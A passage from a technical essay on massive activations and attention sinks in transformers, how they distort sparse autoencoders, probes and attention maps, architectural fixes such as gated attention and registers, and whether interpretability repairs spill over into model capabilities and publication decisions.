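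Luo and colleagues blame the additional softmax, which forces a layer to distribute all its weight over earlier outputs even when none is useful. They add Miller's extra 1 to the denominator of both softmax functions and give less weight to layers whose heads were mostly silent. Across the three models, these changes cut the largest activation by 82% on average and raised accuracy on school mathematics problems in W4A4 by 42%. Both figures are relative to Attention Residuals without the fix, so part of the gain only undoes damage that design had caused.

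In the tiny models of Rizwan and colleagues, Attention Residuals had the opposite effect on outliers. The average peak activation fell from 98 to 39, while the share of attention on the first token hardly changed. Those models had not learned their retrieval task, and they were trained from scratch, whereas Luo and colleagues modified models that were already trained. Kimi K3 combines Attention Residuals with gated attention, and neither experiment tested that combination at a realistic size.

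## Whether models built without the artifacts are easier to interpret

Engineers remove massive activations and attention sinks to make models more efficient or more accurate, but this might also make them easier to interpret. The evidence is limited. Where outliers are smaller, the usual SAE scores are more accurate and rankings of important features are often more stable. But there is little sign that SAEs reconstruct the rest of the activations better, and some of the new designs add parts that researchers would also have to explain.

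### What remains in released models

Of the four open models that Qiu and colleagues compared, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B have all three artifacts, so researchers who study them need to correct for all three. Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss have weaker or fewer attention sinks and no prominent massive activations, but both still have residual sinks. Qiu and colleagues explain that gpt-oss has a learned term in its softmax, so it doesn't need to turn the first token into an extreme vector as other models do.

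Smaller peak activations should help SAEs, because a value's weight in squared error grows with its square. The largest activation in Qwen3-Next, 38.5, adds about 1,500 to a vector's squared length, compared with about 6.9 million for the activation of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B. The benefit depends on the size of ordinary activations in the same model. Qiu and colleagues did not measure PC1's share of the variance.

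### Large but steady channels

How much a residual sink distorts a tool depends on its average value $m$ and its standard deviation $s$ across tokens. Suppose the other channels average zero and have a total variance of $V$. The sink's share of the variance after centering, and the raw cosine similarity of two otherwise unrelated tokens, are then about

$$\text{share} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+V}, \qquad \cos \approx \frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2+V}$$

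If a hypothetical channel has $m = 30$ and $s = 3$, and $V = 400$, the channel holds only 2% of the variance, so it barely affects an SAE trained on centered activations. But the raw cosine between unrelated tokens is 0.69, so a researcher who skips centering would conclude that they are similar.

With $s = 20$, the channel holds half of the variance and the total FVU is half the content FVU, roughly as in Gemma Scope 2. A residual sink therefore distorts an SAE's score unless its value stays steady.

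Another way to repair similarity scores is to multiply each channel by its learned RMSNorm gain before comparing two vectors. In the Qwen team's 24.6-billion-parameter model, the gain for the residual sink falls as low as 0.004, so the next block receives a value of 30 there as if it were 0.12. Applying the gains would remove most of the distortion, but Qiu and colleagues did not compute similarity scores, so the idea is untested.

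Residual sinks also make it harder to judge how strongly the next block responds to a feature. Suppose two tokens have the same values in their ordinary channels, but the sink makes up 0.6 of one vector's length and 0.99 of the other's. After RMSNorm, the same feature is nearly six times larger in the next block's input at the first token. Researchers can correct for this by recording the RMSNorm scale, but SAE feature strengths do not include it.

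### Gemma 2

Among widely studied language models, Google's Gemma 2 models come closest to a natural test. Lieberum and colleagues show that each attention and feed-forward block in these models has an RMSNorm at its end as well as its start. The same change greatly lowered the peak activation in experiments by Sun and colleagues.

Gemma 2 also had the lowest PC1 shares among the ten models that Delisle and Tan tested, about 78% in the 2B model and 70% in the 9B model. These shares are still large because PC1's share, $w_1$, falls slowly as outliers shrink. The ratio $w_1/(1-w_1)$ grows with the square of the outlier's size. If everything else stays the same, an outlier about three times smaller lowers the ratio from 32 to 3.5 and PC1's share from 97% to 78%.

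The table compares the Gemma models with four others. The recurrence columns give the percentage of features that reappear in an SAE trained with a different random seed. For the last column, Delisle and Tan edited five of each SAE's top 50 features and counted how often the edit switched the model's preferred verb form as intended. These edits changed the SAE's reconstruction, while the ones described earlier changed the model's original activations.

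| Model | PC1's share of variance | Recurrence, whole dictionary | Recurrence, top 50 by deletion | Recurrence, top 50 by gradient | Successful verb edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 58% | 92% | 16% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 87% | 46% | 77% |
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 47% | 48% | 54% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 40% | 17% | 32% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 6% | 13% | 0% |
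| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

By the deletion measure, the Gemma models' most important features recur more reliably than the rest of the dictionary, as researchers would hope. Their features that point partly along PC1 also cancel each other less outside PC1. Delisle and Tan measured this cancellation by dividing the sum of the squared lengths of these features' contributions outside PC1 by the squared length of the sum of those contributions. The ratio was 1.9 for Gemma-2-9B, 457 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and about 1 for random sets of features.

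The gradient column is less encouraging. When features are ranked by their strength multiplied by the gradient of the model's loss, the top features of both Gemma models recur less often than the dictionary as a whole. With integrated gradients, a more careful version of this measure, the recurrence rate is 34% for the 2B model and 31% for the 9B model, although the 9B calculation did not fully converge. Training the SAEs without PC1 raises these rates to 87% and 88%. So even with smaller outliers, some people who rank features still need to remove PC1.

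The Gemma SAEs also don't reconstruct activations noticeably better than SAEs for other models. Their content FVU is 21% and 22%, compared with 23% for Pythia-1.4B and 14% for GPT-2. Replacing Gemma-2-2B's activations with the SAE's output raises its prediction loss by 0.089 nats, the same as in Llama-3.1-8B. The smallest increase Delisle and Tan report is 0.065 nats, for Qwen-2.5-7B after they removed PC1 from the SAE's training data.

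The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the extra RMSNorm, because Gemma 2 differs from the other models in its training data, vocabulary and many design choices, and Pythia-70M did about as well on the verb test. In Gemma-2-2B, PC1's share drops from 77% to 15% without the special tokens, and it is 9% if the text never had a BOS token. Much of Gemma's remaining problem therefore comes from a single token that researchers can easily leave out. But Llama-3.1-8B keeps a share of 98% without BOS, so its extreme values do not depend on that token.

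Pythia-1.4B provides better evidence that PC1's share matters, because comparing layers within one model keeps the training data and architecture the same. At layer 12, where PC1 dominates, 8% of the top 50 features recur, compared with 96% without any repair at the last layer, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance. The layers do different work, so this isn't a clean test either.

### Registers in a vision model

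The cleanest comparison comes from DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without human labels. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on its patch activations after layer 8 in several conditions. One used a version of DINOv2 trained with registers, the extra tokens that take over the role of background patches. Others followed the method of Jiang and colleagues and added a register to the already trained model:

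1. They ran 32 images through the model and picked out patches whose vectors were more than ten times as long as the median.
2. They found the neurons in the early layers that were most active on those patches.
3. They redirected the output of the top 2 or top 50 neurons to an added token that started at zero.

This leaves the weights unchanged, so differences in training cannot explain the results.

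| Condition | PC1's share of variance | Longest vector relative to the median | Total FVU | Content FVU | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 34.3% | 28.8% |
| Standard model, SAE trained without PC1 | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 33.3% | 16.6% |
| Added register, 2 neurons | 75.7% | 19 | 8.5% | 34.9% | 25.3% |
| Added register, 50 neurons | 4.0% | 2.3 | 41.5% | 42.9% | 13.8% |
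| Model trained with registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 42.8% | 44.1% | 15.9% |

Registers nearly closed the gap between the two scores by raising the total FVU from 1.3% to more than 40%. The higher figure reflects error that the standard model's score had mostly hidden, so total FVU alone would misleadingly suggest that registers had made the SAE much worse.

The content FVU rose as well, from 34% to 43% or 44%, but the SAE may not be reconstructing ordinary patches any worse. Content FVU divides the error by the variance outside PC1, and the very long patches in the standard model probably supply part of that variance. If those patches are easy to reconstruct, they lower the standard model's FVU, and moving them into a register would raise it even if the SAE reconstructed ordinary patches equally well. Reporting the error on ordinary patches separately would settle the question, but Delisle and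 Tan do not do so.

Fewer features recurred across runs with registers, but fewer also recurred when Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the SAE's input without changing the model. This is likely because features that point mostly along PC1 match one another across runs by sharing that direction. With registers, however, the typical feature's closest match in another run became slightly more similar, with cosine similarity rising from 0.40 to between 0.47 and 0.48.

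Delisle and Tan left the register tokens out of the SAEs' training data. With registers, the outliers are in tokens that a researcher can ignore, much as they are in the BOS token in Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment is also small, with 512 training images and one layer of one model, and it covers only SAEs.

### The Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models

The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* cover three Qwen3 models and four Qwen3.5 models. The outliers that the Qwen team filtered out were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Gated attention, which Qwen3-Next already had, might explain why the Qwen3.5 models had fewer outliers.

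That reading goes beyond the evidence. The paper describes the filter without giving a cause or rates for individual models, and whether these Qwen3.5 models have gated attention is unconfirmed. The collection also includes Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same series as the two worst cases, which *Qwen-Scope* does not single out. Model size or the mixture-of-experts design could therefore matter as much as the attention design.

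### Probes gain little

Removing the artifacts would probably help probes less than SAEs. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on the full activations of eight models to recognise sentiment, topic and emotion. Removing PC1 changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. Accuracy was 86.0% in Gemma-2-2B, 86.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and 86.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B, although PC1 accounts for between 78% and 99.9% of the variance in these models.

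Removing PC1 had mixed effects on probes that predict a quantity. In Llama-3.1-8B, a regression on the full activation explained 62% of the variance in the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing PC1 raised this to 78%. But removing PC1 cut the explained variance in surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the actual next token was, from 55% to 19%. An architecture without outliers might help the first probe, but the second would work as well only if the information it used appeared elsewhere in the activations.

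### What gates add to the problem

Gated attention weakens the stripe under the first token in attention maps, making idle heads harder to spot. In a standard model, a head that puts nearly all its weight on a sink is probably idle. A gated head can be idle wherever it puts its weight, because the gate scales down its output afterwards. For example, if a head gives a word a weight of 0.9 but its gate is at 0.02, the map shows a strong link even though the head contributes almost nothing.

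Researchers can multiply a head's attention map by its gate if the head has only one gate. When each output channel has its own gate, no single number corrects the map, so they have to measure the gated value vectors instead. The softmax term in gpt-oss is easier to interpret, because the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1 and the shortfall shows how idle the head is.

GatedNorm, the Qwen team's gate after RMSNorm, causes a harder problem for interpretability because it multiplies every channel by its own factor, which changes from token to token. In the 2-billion-parameter model, this produces about 115,000 gate values per token. GatedNorm does remove the need for extreme gains. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the learned gain furthest from 1 was 0.73, so raw activations are closer to what RMSNorm passes on.

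RMSNorm on its own is simple to account for. At any token, it passes a feature's direction $\mathbf{d}$ to the next block as $c\,(\boldsymbol{\lambda} \odot \mathbf{d})$, where $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ holds the fixed gains and only the scale $c$ depends on the token. GatedNorm turns this into

$$c\;\mathbf{g} \odot \boldsymbol{\lambda} \odot \mathbf{d}$$

with a gate vector $\mathbf{g}$ that differs between tokens. Suppose a feature has equal parts in two channels with gains of 1. If the gates are 0.9 and 0.1 at one token and 0.1 and 0.9 at another, the block receives directions with a cosine of only 0.22. An SAE would report the same feature at both tokens, while the next block would read two quite different signals.

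A single gate for the whole vector avoids this because it changes only the vector's scale, but it hardly improved the model's loss in the Qwen team's tests. Engineers therefore have the least reason to adopt the version that would be easiest to interpret.

### The experiment that would settle it

The models for a proper test largely exist. Qiu and colleagues trained their 2-billion-parameter models with no gates, with gated attention, and with both gated attention and GatedNorm. They kept the total number of parameters constant but ran no SAEs, probes or other interpretability tools on the models. A full comparison would need these steps:

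1. Train each design several times with different random seeds, and add a model with an extra RMSNorm on every block's output.
2. Train SAEs of the same size on the same layers and texts of every model. For the standard model, also train SAEs with PC1 removed.
3. Compare content FVU, the increase in prediction loss when the SAE replaces the activations, and the recurrence of important features under both deletion and gradient rankings.
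4. Fit the same probes to every model, including probes for deception, and test them on texts that differ in length and subject from the training data.
5. Rank tokens by attention, with gates included, then delete the top-ranked tokens and measure the damage.

The SAEs would be cheap by comparison, since Delisle and Tan needed only five million tokens for each of theirs.

The standard model with PC1 removed is the most important control. If the gated models only match it, SAE researchers can get the same benefit by removing PC1 from a standard model. If they do better, the outliers must interfere with the tools in ways that removing one direction cannot fix, for example through residual sinks. In the DINOv2 results, removing PC1 left a lower content FVU than registers did, which gives no sign of such an advantage, but these results come from a vision model and do not test gates.

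## Whether better safety tools can be kept apart from better models

Citations are a partial record of capability spillover. They miss ideas that spread in conversation, and researchers sometimes cite work they did not need. They are still good enough to check the plausible account that interpretability researchers found massive activations and attention sinks, and that engineers then exploited them.

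### Who used whose findings

Interpretability researchers described an attention sink four years before it had that name. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages to study what it had learned about language, and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separator token, which marks the end of each paragraph. If attention had been spread evenly over a 128-token text, the two separators together would have received about 1/64 of it.

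Clark and colleagues suggested that the separator serves as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. A head that links direct objects to their verbs mostly attended to the separator when it processed words other than nouns. From layer 5 onward, changing the weights on the separator also had very little effect on BERT's predictions. Clark and colleagues had considered whether the separator collects a summary of the text for other heads to read. A head would then have to attend to the whole text when it processes the separator, but more than 90% of the separators' attention went to the separators themselves. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, repeated the no-op idea a year later.

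The citations do not show that the BERT analysis led to StreamingLLM. Xiao and colleagues, who developed StreamingLLM, do not cite the analysis, although their appendix includes a map of BERT attending heavily to the same separator token. They credit a similar observation to two quantization papers, including SmoothQuant, which Xiao also led. MIT HAN Lab's history of the method mentions the BERT finding only as a precedent. According to that history, the discovery came from a summer 2023 internship at Meta on letting a model handle conversations longer than its training texts. The intern found the sinks by plotting Llama-2's attention maps. An interpretability technique therefore did help the engineers, but nearly everyone who works with transformers already used it.

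OpenAI's gpt-oss models came two years later. MIT HAN Lab, which developed StreamingLLM, reports that the models' documentation credits StreamingLLM for the learned term in the softmax. The term is closer in form to the 1 that Evan Miller proposed adding to the denominator. Either way, one group of engineers was drawing on another's work.

GatedNorm draws more on studies of how trained models work. Qiu and colleagues give quantization as one reason to study outliers, and they cite earlier quantization research for the observation that some channels are large on most tokens. They also cite two analyses of trained models, by Kovaleva and colleagues in 2021 and by Sun, Chen and colleagues in 2024, which showed that clipping the outliers severely degrades a model. From this, the Qwen team knew that such an easy remedy would fail. The analyses did inform the engineering, but neither group of analysts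 was trying to repair a safety tool.

In the other direction, Delisle and Tan cite StreamingLLM, the work on registers in vision transformers and several studies of massive activations to explain where the dominant direction in their data comes from. Their repair uses only that direction, PC1, which they compute from saved activations. They did rely on outside knowledge when they chose to put PC1 back before the activations return to the model, because the model uses it for attention sinks. They could have learned that the model needs PC1 without those papers, since replacing the PC1 coefficient with its average more than tripled the prediction loss of Qwen-2.5-7B.

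| Work | Purpose | Sources of its account of the artifacts | Changes the language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT analysis, 2019 | Learn what BERT knows about language | Its own measurements | No |
| StreamingLLM, 2023 | Run models on very long texts | Its own measurements and quantization research | No, only the cache |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Release open-weight models | StreamingLLM, by MIT HAN Lab's account | Yes |
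| GatedNorm, 2026 | Train and quantize models more reliably | Quantization research, analyses of trained models, its own experiments | Yes |
| PC1 removal for SAEs, 2026 | Correct SAE scores and rankings | Its own measurements, with outside work as background | No |

### From a diagnosis to a better model

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) is a clearer case of analysis helping to improve a model. Shi, Wang and colleagues traced the jump to massive activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, and used what they learned about the origin of these activations to change the model. They argue that the first token's key is nearly constant after the jump, which makes attention less responsive to the input.

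Their method, WeMask, loosens the key in every layer after the one where the massive activations emerge:

1. Look at the learned gains of the RMSNorm before the attention block and find the channels with the largest ones.
2. Set those channels to zero in the first token's vector as the attention block reads it.
3. Leave all other tokens as they are.

The share of channels to mask is adjustable, and the method works on a finished model or during fine-tuning. The diagnosis seems to matter for choosing which channels to mask, because performance fell substantially when Shi and colleagues masked random channels or those with the largest activations instead.

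The table gives the best result from five settings, which masked between 10% and 100% of the channels. The model was fine-tuned separately for general instructions, mathematics and safety.

| Test | No masking | Masking only when the model runs | Masking during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five knowledge and reasoning tests | 64.43 | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 500 mathematics problems (Math500) | 43.0 | 43.7 | 45.4 |
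| Competition mathematics (AIME, 2022–2024) | 5.9 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.3 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Avoiding needless refusals (XSTest) | 66.2 | 79.8 | 70.6 |

These gains are weak evidence of a more capable model. Each test compared one unmasked model with five masked versions, so the best masked score could be higher by chance. On Math500, three of the five versions masked during fine-tuning scored below the unmasked model, and the best one led by 2.4 points, about its standard deviation across three runs. The competition set has 90 problems, so the improvement there is about two more correct answers. The school mathematics scores are low for every version, probably because answers were limited to 128 tokens, and a method that only shortened the answers would also raise the scores. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, masking slightly lowered the Math500 score.

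The largest gain was on needless refusals and came from masking all channels of the first token when the model runs. But this also cut the average on the five knowledge and reasoning tests from 64.4 to 37.9 in the model that Shi and colleagues had fine-tuned on general instructions. Masking 70% of the channels still raised the refusal score to 74.0, and the average on those five tests stayed at 64.6. If that result holds up, the model becomes more useful without answering many more harmful requests.

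This work also comes closest to a case in which a flaw in a safety tool contributed to a better model. Shi and colleagues cite Timkey and van Schijndel's study of cosine similarity as evidence that dominant directions degrade a model's representations. That study examined whether a measurement was reliable, and Shi and colleagues use it to help justify changing a model. The study did not supply their method, which depends on where the activations emerge and on the RMSNorm gains. In their impact statement, they identify no risks beyond those of progress in machine learning generally.

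### SAEs as development tools

Alibaba's Qwen team published GatedNorm in January 2026 and a large collection of SAEs a few months later. Dayiheng Liu and Jingren Zhou are listed as authors on both. In *Qwen-Scope*, the team argues that interpretability should go beyond describing language models and become a practical way to control, audit and improve them, and it demonstrates several uses in model development.

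One use is to find gaps in safety training data. The team ran existing safety examples through an SAE for Qwen3-8B and listed the safety-related features that no example activated. A language model then wrote new requests and answers from the descriptions of those features, and the team kept only those that activated the intended feature. The table compares models fine-tuned on general instructions plus different sets of safety examples.

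| Safety examples | Successful attacks | Refusals of harmless requests | Overall safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing and 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing and 4,000 from missing features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With the targeted examples, 8,000 were nearly as good as 120,000. The whole improvement over 8,000 existing examples came from answering more harmless requests, and attacks succeeded slightly more often. The team presents this as a better balance between safety and usefulness, and most users would probably notice the gain in usefulness.

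Multilingual models sometimes slip into a language the user did not ask for. To correct this, the team identified SAE features for particular languages and penalized them during fine-tuning. In Qwen3-1.7B, this cut the share of answers that slipped into Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22%. In Qwen3-8B, with a smaller training set, the share fell only from 0.83% to 0.62%, and the MMLU score dropped by two points.

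The other fault is endless repetition, which is so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning seldom encounters it. The team first tried steering with SAE features to produce better answers for the model to learn from. That failed because steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and could make the text less fluent. They then used a repetition feature to produce bad answers and trained the model to avoid them. This reduced repetition much more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. On a test of multilingual school mathematics, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score rose from 76.6% to 82.4%, compared with 77.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Changes on the other benchmarks were mixed, and *Qwen-Scope* does not claim a general improvement.

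The team also suggests that SAE features could reveal deception, hidden objectives and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The same dictionary could therefore be used for both safety monitoring and training, and a correction that makes SAEs more reliable would make them more reliable for both. This spillover does not depend on anyone explaining massive activations.

For the uses the Qwen team demonstrated, the correction would probably add little. The team finds features by comparing activations on two sets of examples, whereas massive activations corrupt rankings made by deleting features one at a time. It had also left out the most extreme vectors before training its SAEs. The correction did help in Delisle and Tan's verb-editing test, where excluding features aligned with PC1 from the ranking raised the success rate from 0% to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B, 9.0% in GPT-2 and 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A developer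 who selects features by importance would benefit from it as much as a safety researcher would.

### The argument that spillover is unavoidable

People who think that safety tools cannot improve without improving models could make the following case:

1. Safety tools have to handle massive activations and attention sinks, because these distort the tools' results.
2. Researchers cannot handle the artifacts without learning what causes them.
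3. Once developers know the cause, they can build models without the artifacts.
4. Models without the artifacts are better or cheaper to run.

If all four claims are true, anyone who repairs a safety tool also gives developers a way to improve their models. The argument fails if any of the claims is false.

Researchers must handle the artifacts when they use SAE scores, raw attention maps or cosine similarity, but not with every tool. Probes have so far lost almost no accuracy because of them, and older SAEs with an L1 penalty ranked important features consistently without any correction. A researcher who relies only on probes may never need to deal with massive activations.

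### Correcting a tool without knowing the cause

The weakest claim is that researchers need to know what causes an artifact to correct for it. Usually they only need to detect it in their data. In 2018, before anyone had described massive activations in large language models, Mu and Viswanath proposed removing the directions with the most variance. Removing PC1 before training an SAE is essentially the same operation, except that researchers add the removed part back afterwards.

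For a model with 4,096 channels, a researcher needs only the covariance matrix of some saved activations, which has about 17 million entries, and its main eigenvector. An analyst who had never heard of attention sinks could compute both and notice that one direction held 97% of the variance.

Researchers studying BERT handled sinks similarly. *A Primer in BERTology* notes that many studies of attention left out the special tokens and looked at attention between words. Clark and colleagues did so when they tested whether heads track grammar, and found that it hardly changed the accuracy of most heads. They did not need their own explanation of the separator to make this correction. *Qwen-Scope* credits its filter on extreme vectors to an SAE training library that Marks and colleagues released in 2024.

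Delisle and Tan attribute the run-to-run changes in the most important features to the SAE's TopK objective, not to the language model. The repair they tested also changed only the SAE. In ten runs on GPT-2, they initialized one feature exactly along PC1, and the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 5.5% to 68%, though content FVU worsened from 0.149 to 0.165. These results are useful for training SAEs but provide almost no information about how to train language models.

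Some interpretability work does require knowing what causes a sink. Whether to drop a sink from an attention map depends on whether it contributes anything, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone's results suggest that some sinks cancel other contributions. Researchers who want to explain step by step how a head works also have to explain why it attends to a sink when it is otherwise inactive. Ran-Milo and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 produces its sink is one such explanation, and an engineer could use it to decide which parts of the model to change.

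The argument therefore fails for research that corrects a measurement but holds better for research that explains a model. Many projects do some of each. A researcher who finds an artifact while repairing a tool will naturally want to know where it came from, and is free to explain it in the next paper.

### What developers need to know

Developers benefit from knowing what the artifacts do, because removing an outlier from a model is harder than removing it from a saved copy of the activations. Someone who knew only that the values were too large would cap them, but tight caps made the Qwen team's standard model diverge. Qiu and colleagues instead based GatedNorm on the hypothesis that models use outliers to rescale the other activations.

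The hypothesis also led to predictions about design choices that seem unrelated to outliers. Most current models use SwiGLU in their feed-forward blocks because it usually beats the older sigmoid-based GLU. Qiu and colleagues argue that part of SwiGLU's advantage is that it produces larger values, which help the model rescale. If so, the advantage should shrink once a gate does the rescaling. The table shows the final losses of their 2-billion-parameter models.

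| Rescaling in the model | SwiGLU | GLU |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | 1.964 | 1.975 |
| Gated attention | 1.957 | 1.955 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 1.954 | 1.952 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 1.951 | 1.948 |

GLU was worse by 0.011 without gates and better by 0.002 or 0.003 with them. A difference of 0.003 could be due to chance, but the 0.011 gap disappeared, which fits the prediction.

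Gating also closed most of the performance gap between DyT and RMSNorm, which it replaces. The loss was 2.216 with DyT alone, 2.041 with gated attention added, and 1.969 with a gate on the Tanh step as well. That is only 0.018 higher than the loss of the comparable model with RMSNorm. Understanding why outliers exist therefore gives engineers more designs to choose from.

This supports the claim that knowing the cause helps developers. It does not show that they need safety researchers to find it, because the Qwen team ran these experiments themselves. Developers also came up with fixes, such as CogView's extra normalization and Miller's change to the softmax, before anyone had traced how massive activations form.

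The last claim, that removing the artifacts makes better models, is true, but most of the published gains in perplexity are a few percent or less. The claim also leaves out the gains from keeping the artifacts. Xiao and colleagues made text generation up to 22.2 times faster per token than a method that recomputes the recent text at every step. They did so by preserving the first four tokens, without changing the model or its sinks. They needed to know only where the sinks were, which is a simpler fact than what causes them. An interpretability researcher might well publish that location, and engineers can also find it in a few minutes by plotting the attention of any model they can run.

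### What spillover costs and what it buys

Even when a transfer occurs, it matters only if engineers would not have made the discovery soon anyway. In this case they had strong reasons of their own to make it. Xiao and colleagues describe two groups working on similar problems at the same time. Han and colleagues were studying why models fail on long texts and arrived at a similar method. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, also at Meta, found comparable behaviour in vision transformers that same summer. When several groups find the same thing within months, any one group's publication makes little difference to the pace of progress.

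That reply does not apply to every artifact. In 2019, Clark and colleagues described attention heads that do nothing, four years before engineers used the idea to run chatbots. If more engineers had read the analysis closely, they might have fixed the streaming problem earlier. Researchers who study models without a product in mind can be the first to see something useful, and the next artifact they find may be one nobody else is looking for.

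Models that are cheaper to run also help safety researchers. To run their tests on Llama-3.1-70B, Delisle and Tan needed two Nvidia H200 processors and 256 GB of memory, which many university groups do not have. A model that works well in four bits would need fewer processors. Lower running costs also make it easier to monitor long conversations and long sequences of actions by AI agents.

However, greater efficiency does not by itself change the share of a company's computing that goes to safety. Suppose a monitor that reads every token uses a tenth as much computing as generating the text. If both then need only a quarter as much computing, the ratio stays the same. The company can use the computing it saves for more monitoring or for generating four times as much text, and competition favours the second. General efficiency gains help safety researchers most when their budgets are fixed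 and they could not run the model at all before.

Models without the artifacts might also be easier to interpret, but the evidence is still limited, so this is a weak reason to welcome a method that makes models cheaper.

### Positions on publishing interpretability research

Researchers have debated how to weigh such effects for several years, mostly without reference to particular findings. Hendrycks and Mazeika judge research by its balance between safety and general capabilities. Removing PC1 before training an SAE does well by this standard, because it makes a safety tool's results more reliable without changing the language model's scores. GatedNorm would not count as safety research, since it improves the model and nobody has measured its effect on safety tools. The Qwen team does not present it as safety research either.

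WeMask and the targeted safety data in *Qwen-Scope* are harder to classify. Both reduced needless refusals, which made the models more useful to ordinary users but arguably no safer. Whether they meet Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard depends on what one counts as safety.

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, argue that no general answer exists. They would decide case by case, comparing how much a result helps with alignment to how easily others could use it to advance capabilities. They recommend that researchers first share work with high potential to advance capabilities with a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. This comparison separates the findings about massive activations quite well. A method for removing PC1 has almost no direct use in training models, while an explanation of why training fails without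 outliers is obviously useful for it.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, includes better training and more efficient inference among the things interpretability could make possible. On this view, an SAE that helps developers fix a fault in a model is an intended result of the field. Someone who shares Hendrycks and Mazeika's concerns would call that result an externality. The disagreement is about whether faster development is itself dangerous, which research on outliers cannot settle.

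### Publishing, delaying or publishing only corrections

Researchers who find something like massive activations while working on a safety tool can publish everything, hold back their findings for some time, or publish only the corrections that other researchers can apply when they analyse a model.

Publishing everything is easiest to defend when the work corrects an error. Many people use SAEs trained by large laboratories, and they need to know if the SAEs' scores are misleading, as they are in Gemma Scope 2. Delisle and Tan also released their code and SAEs, so others can check their results and reuse the method. Their paper adds nothing to what the Qwen team and others had already published about how to train a model without outliers.

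Delaying publication gains time only if nobody else has the finding. Once a useful idea about sinks was public, developers adopted it quickly. Xiao and colleagues posted their paper in September 2023, and according to MIT HAN Lab, Intel added the method to its software in October. If the group had waited six months, engineers could have read about similar methods from other teams already working on the problem. Holding back the SAE correction would have left safety researchers treating features that appear in only one training run as the most important ones.

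Sharing results within a trusted circle first, as Hobbhahn and Chan suggest, also assumes that safety researchers and model builders are separate groups, but at companies they often are not. GatedNorm and *Qwen-Scope* share some authors, which shows how closely the two groups can be connected, though it doesn't prove that one project used the other's findings. If a trusted circle included a company's interpretability staff, the company's model builders could learn of the finding before the public did.

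Delisle and Tan could have published only their corrections, leaving out the background paragraph on attention sinks, without changing a step of the method. Engineers could still have seen where the outliers are from the tables of how much variance PC1 holds in each model, though they can also measure that themselves. But readers would have lost a way to predict when a correction stops working. Someone who knows which tokens carry a model's extreme values can tell whether discarding the first token will be enough. Without that knowledge, a researcher has to measure again for each new model, which is easy for PC1 but may not be for subtler artifacts.

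Publishing only corrections also does not stop developers from using the corrected tools. If a better SAE helps them select training data, it does so whether or not its makers explained the outliers. Restricting this use would mean withholding the SAEs themselves, including the features that outside researchers need to check models for deception or hidden objectives.

The strongest case for holding something back concerns why networks train better when they can rescale their vectors. Qiu and colleagues found this effect but do not know its cause. A safety researcher who explained it might help model builders more than anyone who repaired an SAE. Delaying the explanation would do little harm to safety tools, because SAE repairs do not depend on it. But it would probably not hold up model builders for long, because the teams that train large models are working on the same question.
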